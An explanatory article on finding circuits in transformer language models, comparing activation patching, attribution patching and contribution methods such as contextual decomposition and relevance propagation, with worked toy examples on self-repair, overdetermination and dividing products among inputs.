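# Finding circuits in transformers by decomposition and relevance propagation

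## Circuits, patching and the idea of reading contributions from an ordinary run

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the individual parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of the work concerns circuits, which are subgraphs of a model's computation that account for a chosen behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually find circuits by patching, which means replacing an internal activation (a value the network computes on the way to its output) with its value on another input and measuring how the output changes. A smaller group of methods leaves the computation unchanged and divides the output of one ordinary run among the parts that produced it. Both approaches rely on the fact that the components of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, pass information to each other by addition.

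### The transformer as a running sum

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears in more circuit studies than any other, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

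The computation at each position starts from an embedding, a vector that encodes the token and, in GPT-2, its place in the sequence. Every head and every MLP then adds an output vector of the same length. The running sum is the residual stream. In slightly simplified notation from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, layer $l$ changes the stream at position $i$ as follows:

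$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}_i^{l,h} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{l}$$

Nothing overwrites the stream, so the input to any component is the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added.

An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the residual vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot products of the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions $j \le i$, after scaling and a softmax, give the attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix:

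$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

An MLP processes each position separately. It computes $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. The neurons are the entries of $g(xW_{in})$.

Before each attention block and each MLP, the model normalizes the residual vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes it hard to separate the contributions of the terms that sum to the residual vector, because the standard deviation depends on all of them. Freezing the standard deviation, which means treating it as a constant at its value in the current run, turns LayerNorm into a linear map plus a constant.

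At the last position, a final normalization and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turn the residual vector into logits. Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so if we freeze or ignore the final normalization, the logits are also a sum, with one term $\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}W_U$ for each head, one term $\mathrm{MLP}^{l}W_U$ for each MLP, and one for the embedding.

### Circuits, nodes and edges

The same structure lets us treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are components, which can be attention heads, MLPs, neurons or learned features. A learned feature is a direction in the activations that a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, has identified. An edge from $u$ to $v$ represents the direct input that $u$ gives $v$, which is $u$'s output as one term in the sum that $v$ receives. The residual stream carries every output forward, so a node has edges to all downstream nodes, not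 only those in the next layer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when the nodes are heads and MLPs.

Researchers differ on whether a circuit must also be, by definition, the smallest subgraph that does the job. Hanna and colleagues define it as minimal, while Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, require only that it be sufficient. A task may not have a unique circuit in any case. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models of the open Pythia family. Repeated extractions under the same conditions gave different subgraphs, which proved functionally interchangeable when tested.

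### Activation patching, step by step

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model's average was 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

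Patching needs a second prompt, the counterfactual input, on which the right answer differs. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" will do: now Mary gives the drink, and "John" is correct. To test one attention head:

1. Run the model on the original (clean) prompt and record the logit difference, say 3.5.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store the head's output.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored one. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered value.
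4. Record the new logit difference, say 1.0. The head's counterfactual effect is 1.0 − 3.5 = −2.5.
5. Do the same for every other component, and average over many pairs of prompts.

For a node $n$ and a metric $m$, the effect is

$$I(n) = m\big(x_{clean} \mid do(n \leftarrow n(x_{cf}))\big) - m(x_{clean})$$

where $do$ marks the intervention and $x_{cf}$ is the counterfactual input.

Patching can also go the other way, copying activations from the clean run into the counterfactual run to see which ones restore the right answer. The two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a behaviour that needs two components intact, so breaking either one disrupts it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect.

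Wang and colleagues also used path patching, a finer variant that replaces a head's output only where it enters chosen later components, and so tests the edges between components. They found a circuit of 26 heads. In outline, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to shift attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

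Patching finds only components that behave differently on the two prompts. In both versions of the sentence above, the next word should be a name, so a component that detects this behaves the same on both and scores near zero. Finding it would require a different counterfactual prompt.

### Automating the search

Two tasks besides IOI recur in the literature. The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should put more probability on end years above 32 than on the rest. In the docstring task, a four-layer transformer without MLPs has to continue a Python function's documentation with the name of the function's next argument.

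Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned patching into an algorithm, ACDC. It starts with the whole graph $G$ as the candidate circuit $H$ and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node $v$ it tries removing each incoming edge $w \to v$ by giving that edge its activation from the counterfactual input. The edge stays out for good if

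$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the candidate's output probabilities are from the full model's, and the threshold $\tau$ controls how sparse the circuit becomes. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68. However, ACDC's results varied with the metric and the kind of replacement activation, and in one case with the order in which it visited the edges.

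Attribution patching replaces the many interventions with a gradient. The idea, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, set out, is to treat the metric as a linear function of each activation near its current value:

$$I(n) \approx \big(n(x_{cf}) - n(x_{clean})\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\Big|_{x_{clean}}$$

Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives the gradients for all nodes at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended this to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, calling the method edge attribution patching (EAP). The output of node $u$ is added to the input of node $v$, so a change in the output changes the input by the same amount. The score of the edge is therefore $(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\nabla_v m$, where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $\nabla_v m$ is the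 gradient of $m$ with respect to the input of $v$. EAP keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. On the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks taken together, it recovered the manually identified circuits better than ACDC did.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Components that score well individually may not work together, so researchers test the circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it. Ablating a component removes its information by setting its activation to zero, to a mean, or to its value on a counterfactual input. Setting it to zero is the simplest choice but the most disruptive, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, later components may depend on its average activation as a constant. Mean ablation preserves that constant and removes only what varies over a reference set of prompts. For IOI, they took the mean over sentences with three unrelated names, which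 preserves the information that a name is present but removes the name's identity.

Faithfulness is the fraction of the model's task performance that remains. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model, $m(C)$ the metric when only the circuit is intact, and $m(\emptyset)$ the metric with everything ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. The ratio can exceed 1, because some components work against the right answer and a circuit that omits them can outscore the model. Wang and colleagues used a plainer measure without the $m(\emptyset)$ terms, by which their 26 heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference. The two measures coincide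 only where the fully ablated model scores zero.

A faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which ablation produced it. Changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of two discovery methods, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit work, reports several checks side by side. Because circuit size also matters, the benchmark *MIB* (2025) measures faithfulness at a range of sizes and uses the area under the resulting curve and the area between the curve and 1.

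### Reasons to look for an alternative

Exact patching requires one forward pass per intervention. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but impractical for the neurons of a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching avoids that computation but introduces an error. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that its scores correlated only weakly with those of true patching ($R^2$ = 0.27). Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons it misses important components. The first is that the softmax is flat when an attention weight is already close to one, so the gradient almost vanishes even if the counterfactual activation would change the weight a lot. The second is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel,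 so a small error in either can swamp the total. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write the error for a change $\delta$ in an activation as $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ plus a smaller remainder, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Most of the error comes from nonlinearities downstream of the patched component, so a correction that considers only that component fails. One extra backward pass does remove the leading term, so the error is at least as much a reason to improve attribution patching as to abandon it.

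The counterfactual prompt is harder to avoid, because the corrected versions need it too. Someone has to write matched pairs for every task, and ordinary text seldom comes with a partner that differs in one relevant respect. The choice of counterfactual also affects the result. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which different counterfactual designs for the same task led to different circuits. Zero ablation needs no second prompt, but it puts the model in a state it may never reach by itself.

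### Dividing the output of a single run

The alternative is to split the output of an ordinary run into contributions from each component. For the IOI prompt, this means projecting each component's output onto the difference between the unembedding vectors of "Mary" and "John". With the final normalization frozen, these projections add up to the logit difference, apart from any constant bias. For example, a logit difference of 3.0 might consist of 2.2 from head A, 1.1 from head B, and −0.3 from everything else together.

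Head A's contribution can be divided in the same way. Its output is a weighted sum of residual vectors from earlier positions, and each of those vectors is itself a sum. If the attention weights are frozen, the 2.2 splits exactly into parts, perhaps 1.5 from the embedding of "Mary", 0.5 from the first MLP at that position and 0.2 from the rest. Repeating this until only embeddings remain gives a score for every edge along the way, without a second prompt or any change to the activations.

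Nonlinear steps are difficult because their output is not a simple sum of contributions from their inputs, so some rule has to assign the shares. Freezing the attention weights is one such rule. It assigns all of head A's credit to the content the head copied and none to the components that made it attend to "Mary" rather than "John", although patching evidence indicates that those components are a central part of the IOI circuit.

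Three families of methods follow this plan with different rules. Contextual decomposition splits every activation into a relevant part, which comes from a chosen source, and an irrelevant part. It carries both forward to the output, with a separate pass for each source. The information flow routes method uses the activations from one forward pass, working back from the output and keeping the edges that contribute a large enough share of each sum. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the output score backward through the layers, using local rules meant to keep the total constant. Its offshoot, relevance patching (RelP), is attribution patching with LRP coefficients in place of gradients, so it still requires a counterfactual prompt.

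## Contribution to an output and counterfactual effect on it

A component's contribution is its share of an output the model produced. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between that output and the one the model would give if the component's activation had a different value. The two often agree, because removing a component that supplies much of an output usually lowers that output. They can also differ completely, and models small enough to work out by hand show when this happens.

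### Three toy models

Suppose component A adds 5 to an output and component B adds 3, for a total of 8. On the counterfactual prompt, A still adds 5 but B adds −2. Patching A changes nothing, so A's contribution is 5 but its effect is 0. Patching B lowers the output from 8 to 3, so B's contribution is 3 but its effect is 5.

The same gap appears on real prompts. In the IOI example, a component that detects that a name should come next has almost no effect, but a contribution method can still credit it. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) found several heads in GPT-2 small that contributed on nearly every IOI prompt but were missing from the circuit Wang and colleagues found by patching. Subtracting the results for prompts with three different names removed these heads, because they were just as active on those prompts.

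Contribution and counterfactual effect also differ when inputs are redundant or when the output needs both of them. Suppose the output is max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 on the prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Replacing either input alone leaves the other at 1, so the output stays at 1 and each input has an effect of zero, although nothing else supplies the output. If the output is instead min(a, b), which is a logical AND for zeros and ones, replacing either input lowers the output to 0. Each input then has an effect of 1, and the effects sum to 2 for an output of 1.

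| Output | Value on the prompt | Fall on replacing a alone | Fall on replacing both | Rise on restoring a alone in the counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Contributions must add up to the output, so they can't be 0 and 0 for the maximum or 1 and 1 for the minimum. A rule that treats a and b alike gives each a half in both cases. Its scores are therefore the same whether either input is enough on its own or both are needed, but patching in both directions distinguishes the two cases.

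*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes whole circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. Replacing activations in the clean run finds all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but misses some inputs to OR gates. Restoring clean activations in the counterfactual run finds all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but misses some inputs to AND gates. A greedy search such as ACDC keeps only one input to each OR gate, because the last input becomes essential once the search has removed the others. A gradient estimate such as EAP can miss all the inputs to an OR gate. The circuit needs only one input per OR gate to perform the task, so a faithfulness test doesn't detect that the others are missing.

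### Direct and total effect

The size of an effect also depends on how much of the network is free to respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish a component's total effect from its direct effect. The total effect is what activation patching normally measures, with everything downstream free to recompute. For the direct effect, replace the activation but hold every other component at its value from the ordinary run. If a component's output is $a$ and its replacement is $\tilde{a}$, the direct effect on the logits is

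$$\frac{(\tilde{a} - a)\,G\,W_U}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the divisor in the final normalization, frozen at its value in the ordinary run, and $G$ is the normalization's learned scale. With $\tilde{a} = 0$, this is the component's contribution to the logits with the sign reversed. Along the direct path to the output, then, contribution and effect are the same quantity. They come apart because of what later components do.

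Direct effects alone are not enough to find a circuit. Only components at the last position can affect the output directly, because information at earlier positions must pass through an attention head to reach it. A head that detects the second "John" at the position where it occurs therefore has a direct effect of zero, even if the name movers depend on it heavily.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how a total effect can be zero when the direct effect isn't. An input $u$ sets $x = u$, and the output is $y = x + f(x, u)$. In the erasure version, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always 0. In the self-repair version, $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$, but becomes $u$ if someone sets $x$ to 0, so $y$ remains $u$. In both versions, setting $x$ to 0 has a direct effect of $-u$ and a total effect of 0. We can distinguish the two versions by tracing contributions back far enough. In the self-repair version,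 $x$ supplied the whole output, whereas in the erasure version its net contribution is zero, because $f$ got its value from $x$ and subtracted what $x$ had added.

### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first saw self-repair in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of the name movers' function. The researchers suspected that GPT-2 compensates this way because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables units during training.

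McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt they replaced one layer's output at the last position with its value on other prompts, using 15 replacements, and compared every layer's direct effect before and after. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own addition and may also break later layers that use it. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer typically contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

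*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same behaviour in single heads and on general text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair on a million tokens of the model's training text, as did heads in other model families. But the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

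Some of this repair is a by-product of the ablation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual vector, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this amounts to around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. A contribution computed with the normalization frozen leaves out this amplification.

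Another mechanism that involves no backup is cancellation by a later neuron. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron, reading the head's output, subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, $0.7x has been repaired, but no other component has taken over the head's function. The head's direct contribution overstated its net effect on the logit.

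Cancellation of this kind seems to be common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2, on which most circuit methods have been tried, was one of the two exceptions, so those tests reveal little of the problem. The next layer may partly cancel a large contribution, and a method that scores layers separately will miss this.

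### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Philosophers knew about these difficulties before researchers began patching transformers. On a counterfactual theory of causation, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted this theory along with its known problems. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks arrive together, either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither throw caused the break. This is called overdetermination, and max(a, b) is its arithmetic equivalent. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is called preemption, and backup heads are an example.

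Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already known and see which others start to matter. Overdetermination offers no such starting point, and testing every combination of components is infeasible. It is less clear how often overdetermination occurs. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that parallel causes in a network usually add up, so each has some measurable effect.

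Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, come close to providing a case. They found two subgraphs of GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges. Each chose the right name on every IOI prompt with all other edges set to zero. This isn't quite like Suzy and Billy, because neither subgraph could compensate for the loss of the other when the rest of the network was running. Removing either one brought accuracy down to about 46%, even though most of the other was still in place.

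Mueller also objects that counterfactual dependence isn't transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have lived had there been no boulder. Similarly, component A in a circuit can strongly affect component B, and B can strongly affect the output, while patching A leaves the output almost unchanged. A search that keeps only components that affect the output will drop A and leave B unexplained.

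This happened in a circuit that Marks and colleagues found for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. The circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with no inputs. Mueller ran the same method with that feature as the target and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of number sequences and then of increasing sequences. A contribution method that works back from node to node automatically keeps such local causes, but it may also keep many components with no bearing on the behaviour under study.

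Mueller considers replacing counterfactuals with a theory in which a cause transfers some conserved quantity to its effect, and likens this to the approach of Ferrando and Voita. However, they judge importance by the similarity between vectors, which doesn't guarantee a faithful subgraph. Mueller recommends keeping counterfactuals, which are easy to produce in a neural network, but using more varied data, injecting activations as well as ablating them, and testing components in combination.

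### Measuring interactions

Several groups took up the last of these suggestions in 2026. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show exactly how the two directions of patching differ. Write $Y(x, M')$ for the output on the clean prompt $x$ with one component set to its counterfactual value $M'$, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

$$Y(x, M) - Y(x, M') = \big[Y(x', M) - Y(x', M')\big] + \mathrm{INT}$$

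The left side is how much replacing the component in the clean run lowers the output. The bracket is how much restoring it in the counterfactual run raises the output. The interaction, INT, measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is 0 for a + b, −1 for max(a, b) and +1 for min(a, b).

In the IOI circuit, a head's measured effect can depend mostly on its interaction with other heads. Restoring the name mover L9H9 alone raises the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head, but replacing it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. Heads that detect the repeated name have almost no effect when restored alone but a clear one when replaced, because other heads must be working normally to use their information. Ranking heads by either measure alone therefore leaves out part of the circuit.

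Sets of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, favouring the wrong name, when the circuit is ablated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searches for backups directly. On its IOI prompts, ablating the three main name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by just 0.28. Ablating these three together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest. The method measures each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941 (1 is perfect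 and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. Contribution scores have a similar limit, since they give no credit to a head that adds nothing in the ordinary run. The drawback of conditional co-ablation is that the researcher must already know which components to remove first.

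*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) tries to do without that knowledge. It borrows the idea of a witness, a fact held fixed during the test, from the philosophy of causation. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, Suzy's throw makes a difference again. In a transformer, witnesses are components downstream of the patched ones, pinned to their original values so that they can't compensate. Ordinary patching made the backup name movers in GPT-2 appear more important than the main ones, with an effect of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the main heads. Averaging over many choices of witnesses reversed the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the main heads. Pinning nothing gives the total effect and pinning everything downstream gives the direct effect, so this average is a compromise between them.

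Their algorithm, JuntaLearner, makes the search practical by giving each head a trainable score. It repeatedly samples sets of heads, choosing high-scoring heads more often, patches each set, and adjusts the scores towards the sets whose patching reduces the model's performance most. The sets start large and shrink during training. The researchers tested it on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With one configuration per model, it averaged 0.65 on a measure of how much performance drops when a circuit is removed, weighted towards small circuits. Exact patching of single heads scored 0.64 and EAP 0.56.

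The gain over exact patching is small, and witnesses don't clearly account for it. Training on shrinking sets rather than single heads improved the scores on all three models, but pinning every eligible witness made them worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, pinning produced circuits more specific to their task but made the other scores somewhat worse. The practical advantage is speed on a large model. For Llama, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

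### The choice of baseline

All these effects depend on the value that replaces the activation. Suppose a component adds 5 to the output on the prompt, 4 on average over a dataset, and 5 on the counterfactual prompt. Replacing its activation lowers the output by 5 if the replacement is zero, by 1 if it is the mean, and by 0 if it comes from the counterfactual prompt. A zero baseline therefore measures everything the component adds, a mean baseline its departure from its usual output, and a counterfactual baseline only the difference in what it adds on the two prompts.

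Like zeros, means can be values that the model would never produce, as Conmy and colleagues note in describing earlier work. For instance, if the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which they never reach. Zeros disturb normalization the most. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the final LayerNorm's divisor on all of these tokens, while replacing it with an activation from unrelated text reduced the divisor on about 91% of them.

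A counterfactual prompt keeps the activations realistic, but whoever writes it decides in advance which differences will count. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in their study of interactions, compared two counterfactuals for IOI. Head L5H5 ranked second among all 144 heads when the counterfactual used three different names, which removed the repetition, but fell out of the top 26 when it swapped the two names and kept the repetition. Ferrando and Voita make a similar complaint about the greater-than task, where a small change to the contrast template alters which heads seem to matter.

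Contribution methods differ in how far they avoid choosing a baseline. Information flow routes need no baseline activation, because they score an edge by how close its vector is to the sum it joins. The zero vector is still a reference point, since the score measures how much closer the edge's vector is to the sum than the zero vector is. The transformer version of contextual decomposition starts from a component's deviation from its mean activation, so a component whose activation stays near its mean gets a low score. RelP keeps the activation difference of attribution patching, so a component that adds 5 on both prompts scores zero. Contextual decomposition and RelP are therefore partly contrastive. Other things being equal, we should expect them to agree with patching more than information flow routes do.

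### Which question each quantity answers

Effects are the relevant quantity for anyone who wants to change a model. They measure what a specific intervention does, and predictions about them can be tested. To remove a behaviour, it isn't enough to know the effects of single components, because dormant backups may restore it. Contributions are even less useful here, because a backup that played no part in the ordinary run has a contribution of zero.

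Contributions are better suited to explaining what happened in a particular run. They can credit a head that wrote the answer even if another head would have written it in its absence, and they can include the generic components that a counterfactual prompt cancels out. But the function max(a, b) doesn't determine how to divide its output between two equal inputs. Someone has to choose a rule, and an ablation can't show that an equal split is right and another is wrong.

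Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" would be of a head with a high direct effect if later layers fully compensate for its removal, and leave open whether such a head is irrelevant or important but backed up. The head may well have supplied the answer even though removing it would have changed nothing, and no single number can express both facts. For the same reason, a head can appear in a contribution circuit but not in a patching circuit without either method being wrong. Ablating the head with a zero or mean baseline, alone and together with likely backups, can help show whether the counterfactual prompt cancelled its effect, another component compensated for it, or the contribution method overstated its contribution.

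## Dividing the output of a nonlinear operation among its inputs

Contribution methods divide activations into parts and have to carry that division through every operation in the model. Suppose an activation is the sum of a relevant part β and an irrelevant part γ, as in contextual decomposition. A linear map $f$, such as multiplication by a weight matrix, preserves this division exactly, because $f(\beta + \gamma) = f(\beta) + f(\gamma)$.

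Three other operations in a transformer are not linear. Attention and the MLPs of most recent models multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Activation functions such as tanh are applied to the sum of their inputs, and the result generally differs from applying the function to each input separately and adding the outputs. Many layers also add a bias, a learned constant that comes from neither β nor γ. Different rules for dividing the output of these operations can give the same component very different scores.

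### The cross terms of a product

Take two factors that each have a relevant and an irrelevant part, (2 + 1) and (3 + 1), where 2 and 3 are the relevant parts. Their product is 12, and multiplying it out gives four terms:

$$(2+1)(3+1) = \underbrace{2\cdot 3}_{6} + \underbrace{2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 3}_{5} + \underbrace{1\cdot 1}_{1}$$

Multiplying the relevant parts gives 6, and multiplying the irrelevant parts gives 1. The other 5 comes from the cross terms, each of which multiplies a relevant part by an irrelevant one. The rules for products differ only in how they treat this 5.

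The strictest rule credits the relevant parts with only the pure term, 6, and counts the cross terms as irrelevant. Contextual decomposition started from this principle. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) expanded the products inside a recurrent network and counted a term as relevant only if it contained nothing, apart from biases, from outside the chosen phrase. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) kept the principle when they adapted the method to transformers as CD-T in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*.

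Freezing one factor makes the product linear in the other. If the first factor is frozen at 3, the product is 3 · (3 + 1), and the relevant part gets 9. If the second is frozen at 4, the product is 4 · (2 + 1), and the relevant part gets 8. The LRP literature calls this the signal-take-all rule, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The rule treats the frozen factor as a gate and assigns all the credit to the other factor, the signal.

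Splitting the cross terms equally gives the relevant parts 6 + 2.5 = 8.5. This is their Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among participants. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total, taken over every order in which the participants can be added. The relevant parts raise the product from 0 to 6 when they come first and from 1 to 12 when they come second, so their average contribution is (6 + 11) / 2 = 8.5.

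The 11 is also the effect of ablation, since setting 2 and 3 to zero lowers the product from 12 to 1.

| Rule | Score of 2 and 3 | Score of the two 1s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure relevant term only | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Freeze the first factor | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Freeze the second factor | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Split the cross terms equally | 8.5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Set to zero | 11 | 6 | 17 |

The ablation effects sum to 17 because both include the cross terms. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formula for the two directions of patching, the 11 is the fall from replacing the relevant parts, the 6 is the rise from restoring them, and the interaction is their difference, 5.

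Suppose instead that the product is (2 + 0)(0 + 4) = 8, where the relevant source supplies all of the first factor and none of the second. The whole output is then a cross term. Keeping only pure terms gives the source no credit, although the output would be zero without it. This rule would therefore miss a component that controls how much of another component's output gets through. Freezing gives the source 0 or 8, depending on which factor the researcher freezes. The equal split gives it 4, but would also give it 4 if it supplied the second factor instead, so the researcher can't tell from the score whether the source controlled how much got through or supplied what got through.

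### Why gradient times input doubles a product

Software for LRP rarely expands products like this. It usually computes gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. These scores add up to the output for a linear function without a constant, but to twice the output for a product $ab$. The derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, so $a$ gets a score of $ab$, and so does $b$.

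In the example, the relevant parts get 2 · 4 + 3 · 3 = 17 and the irrelevant parts get 1 · 4 + 1 · 3 = 7, for a total of 24 instead of 12. The 17 is the sum of the two frozen versions, 8 and 9. Halving it gives their average, 8.5, which matches the equal split. This correction is called the half rule.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, derive the rule for the gated MLPs in models such as Llama 3. A gated MLP reads its input through two matrices and multiplies the results entry by entry:

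$$h(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x$$

Here $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Freezing $\sigma$ at its current values, collected in a vector $s$, leaves

$$h(x) = s \odot W_{gate}\,x \odot W_{up}\,x$$

Multiplying $x$ by a number $\alpha$ now multiplies each of the two matrix products by $\alpha$, so $h(\alpha x) = \alpha^2 h(x)$. Functions with this property are homogeneous of degree 2. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ gives

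$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = 2\alpha\,h(x)$$

and setting $\alpha = 1$ turns the left side into gradient times input and the right side into $2h(x)$. This is a case of Euler's theorem, by which gradient times input equals $k$ times the output for any homogeneous function of degree $k$. Dividing the gradient by two at the multiplication therefore restores conservation, provided that the two matrix products have no biases.

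The doubling would change which components rank highest, because it happens once for every gated MLP that a path goes through. The score of a path through ten of them would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too large, while the score of a path that bypasses them along the residual stream would be unaffected.

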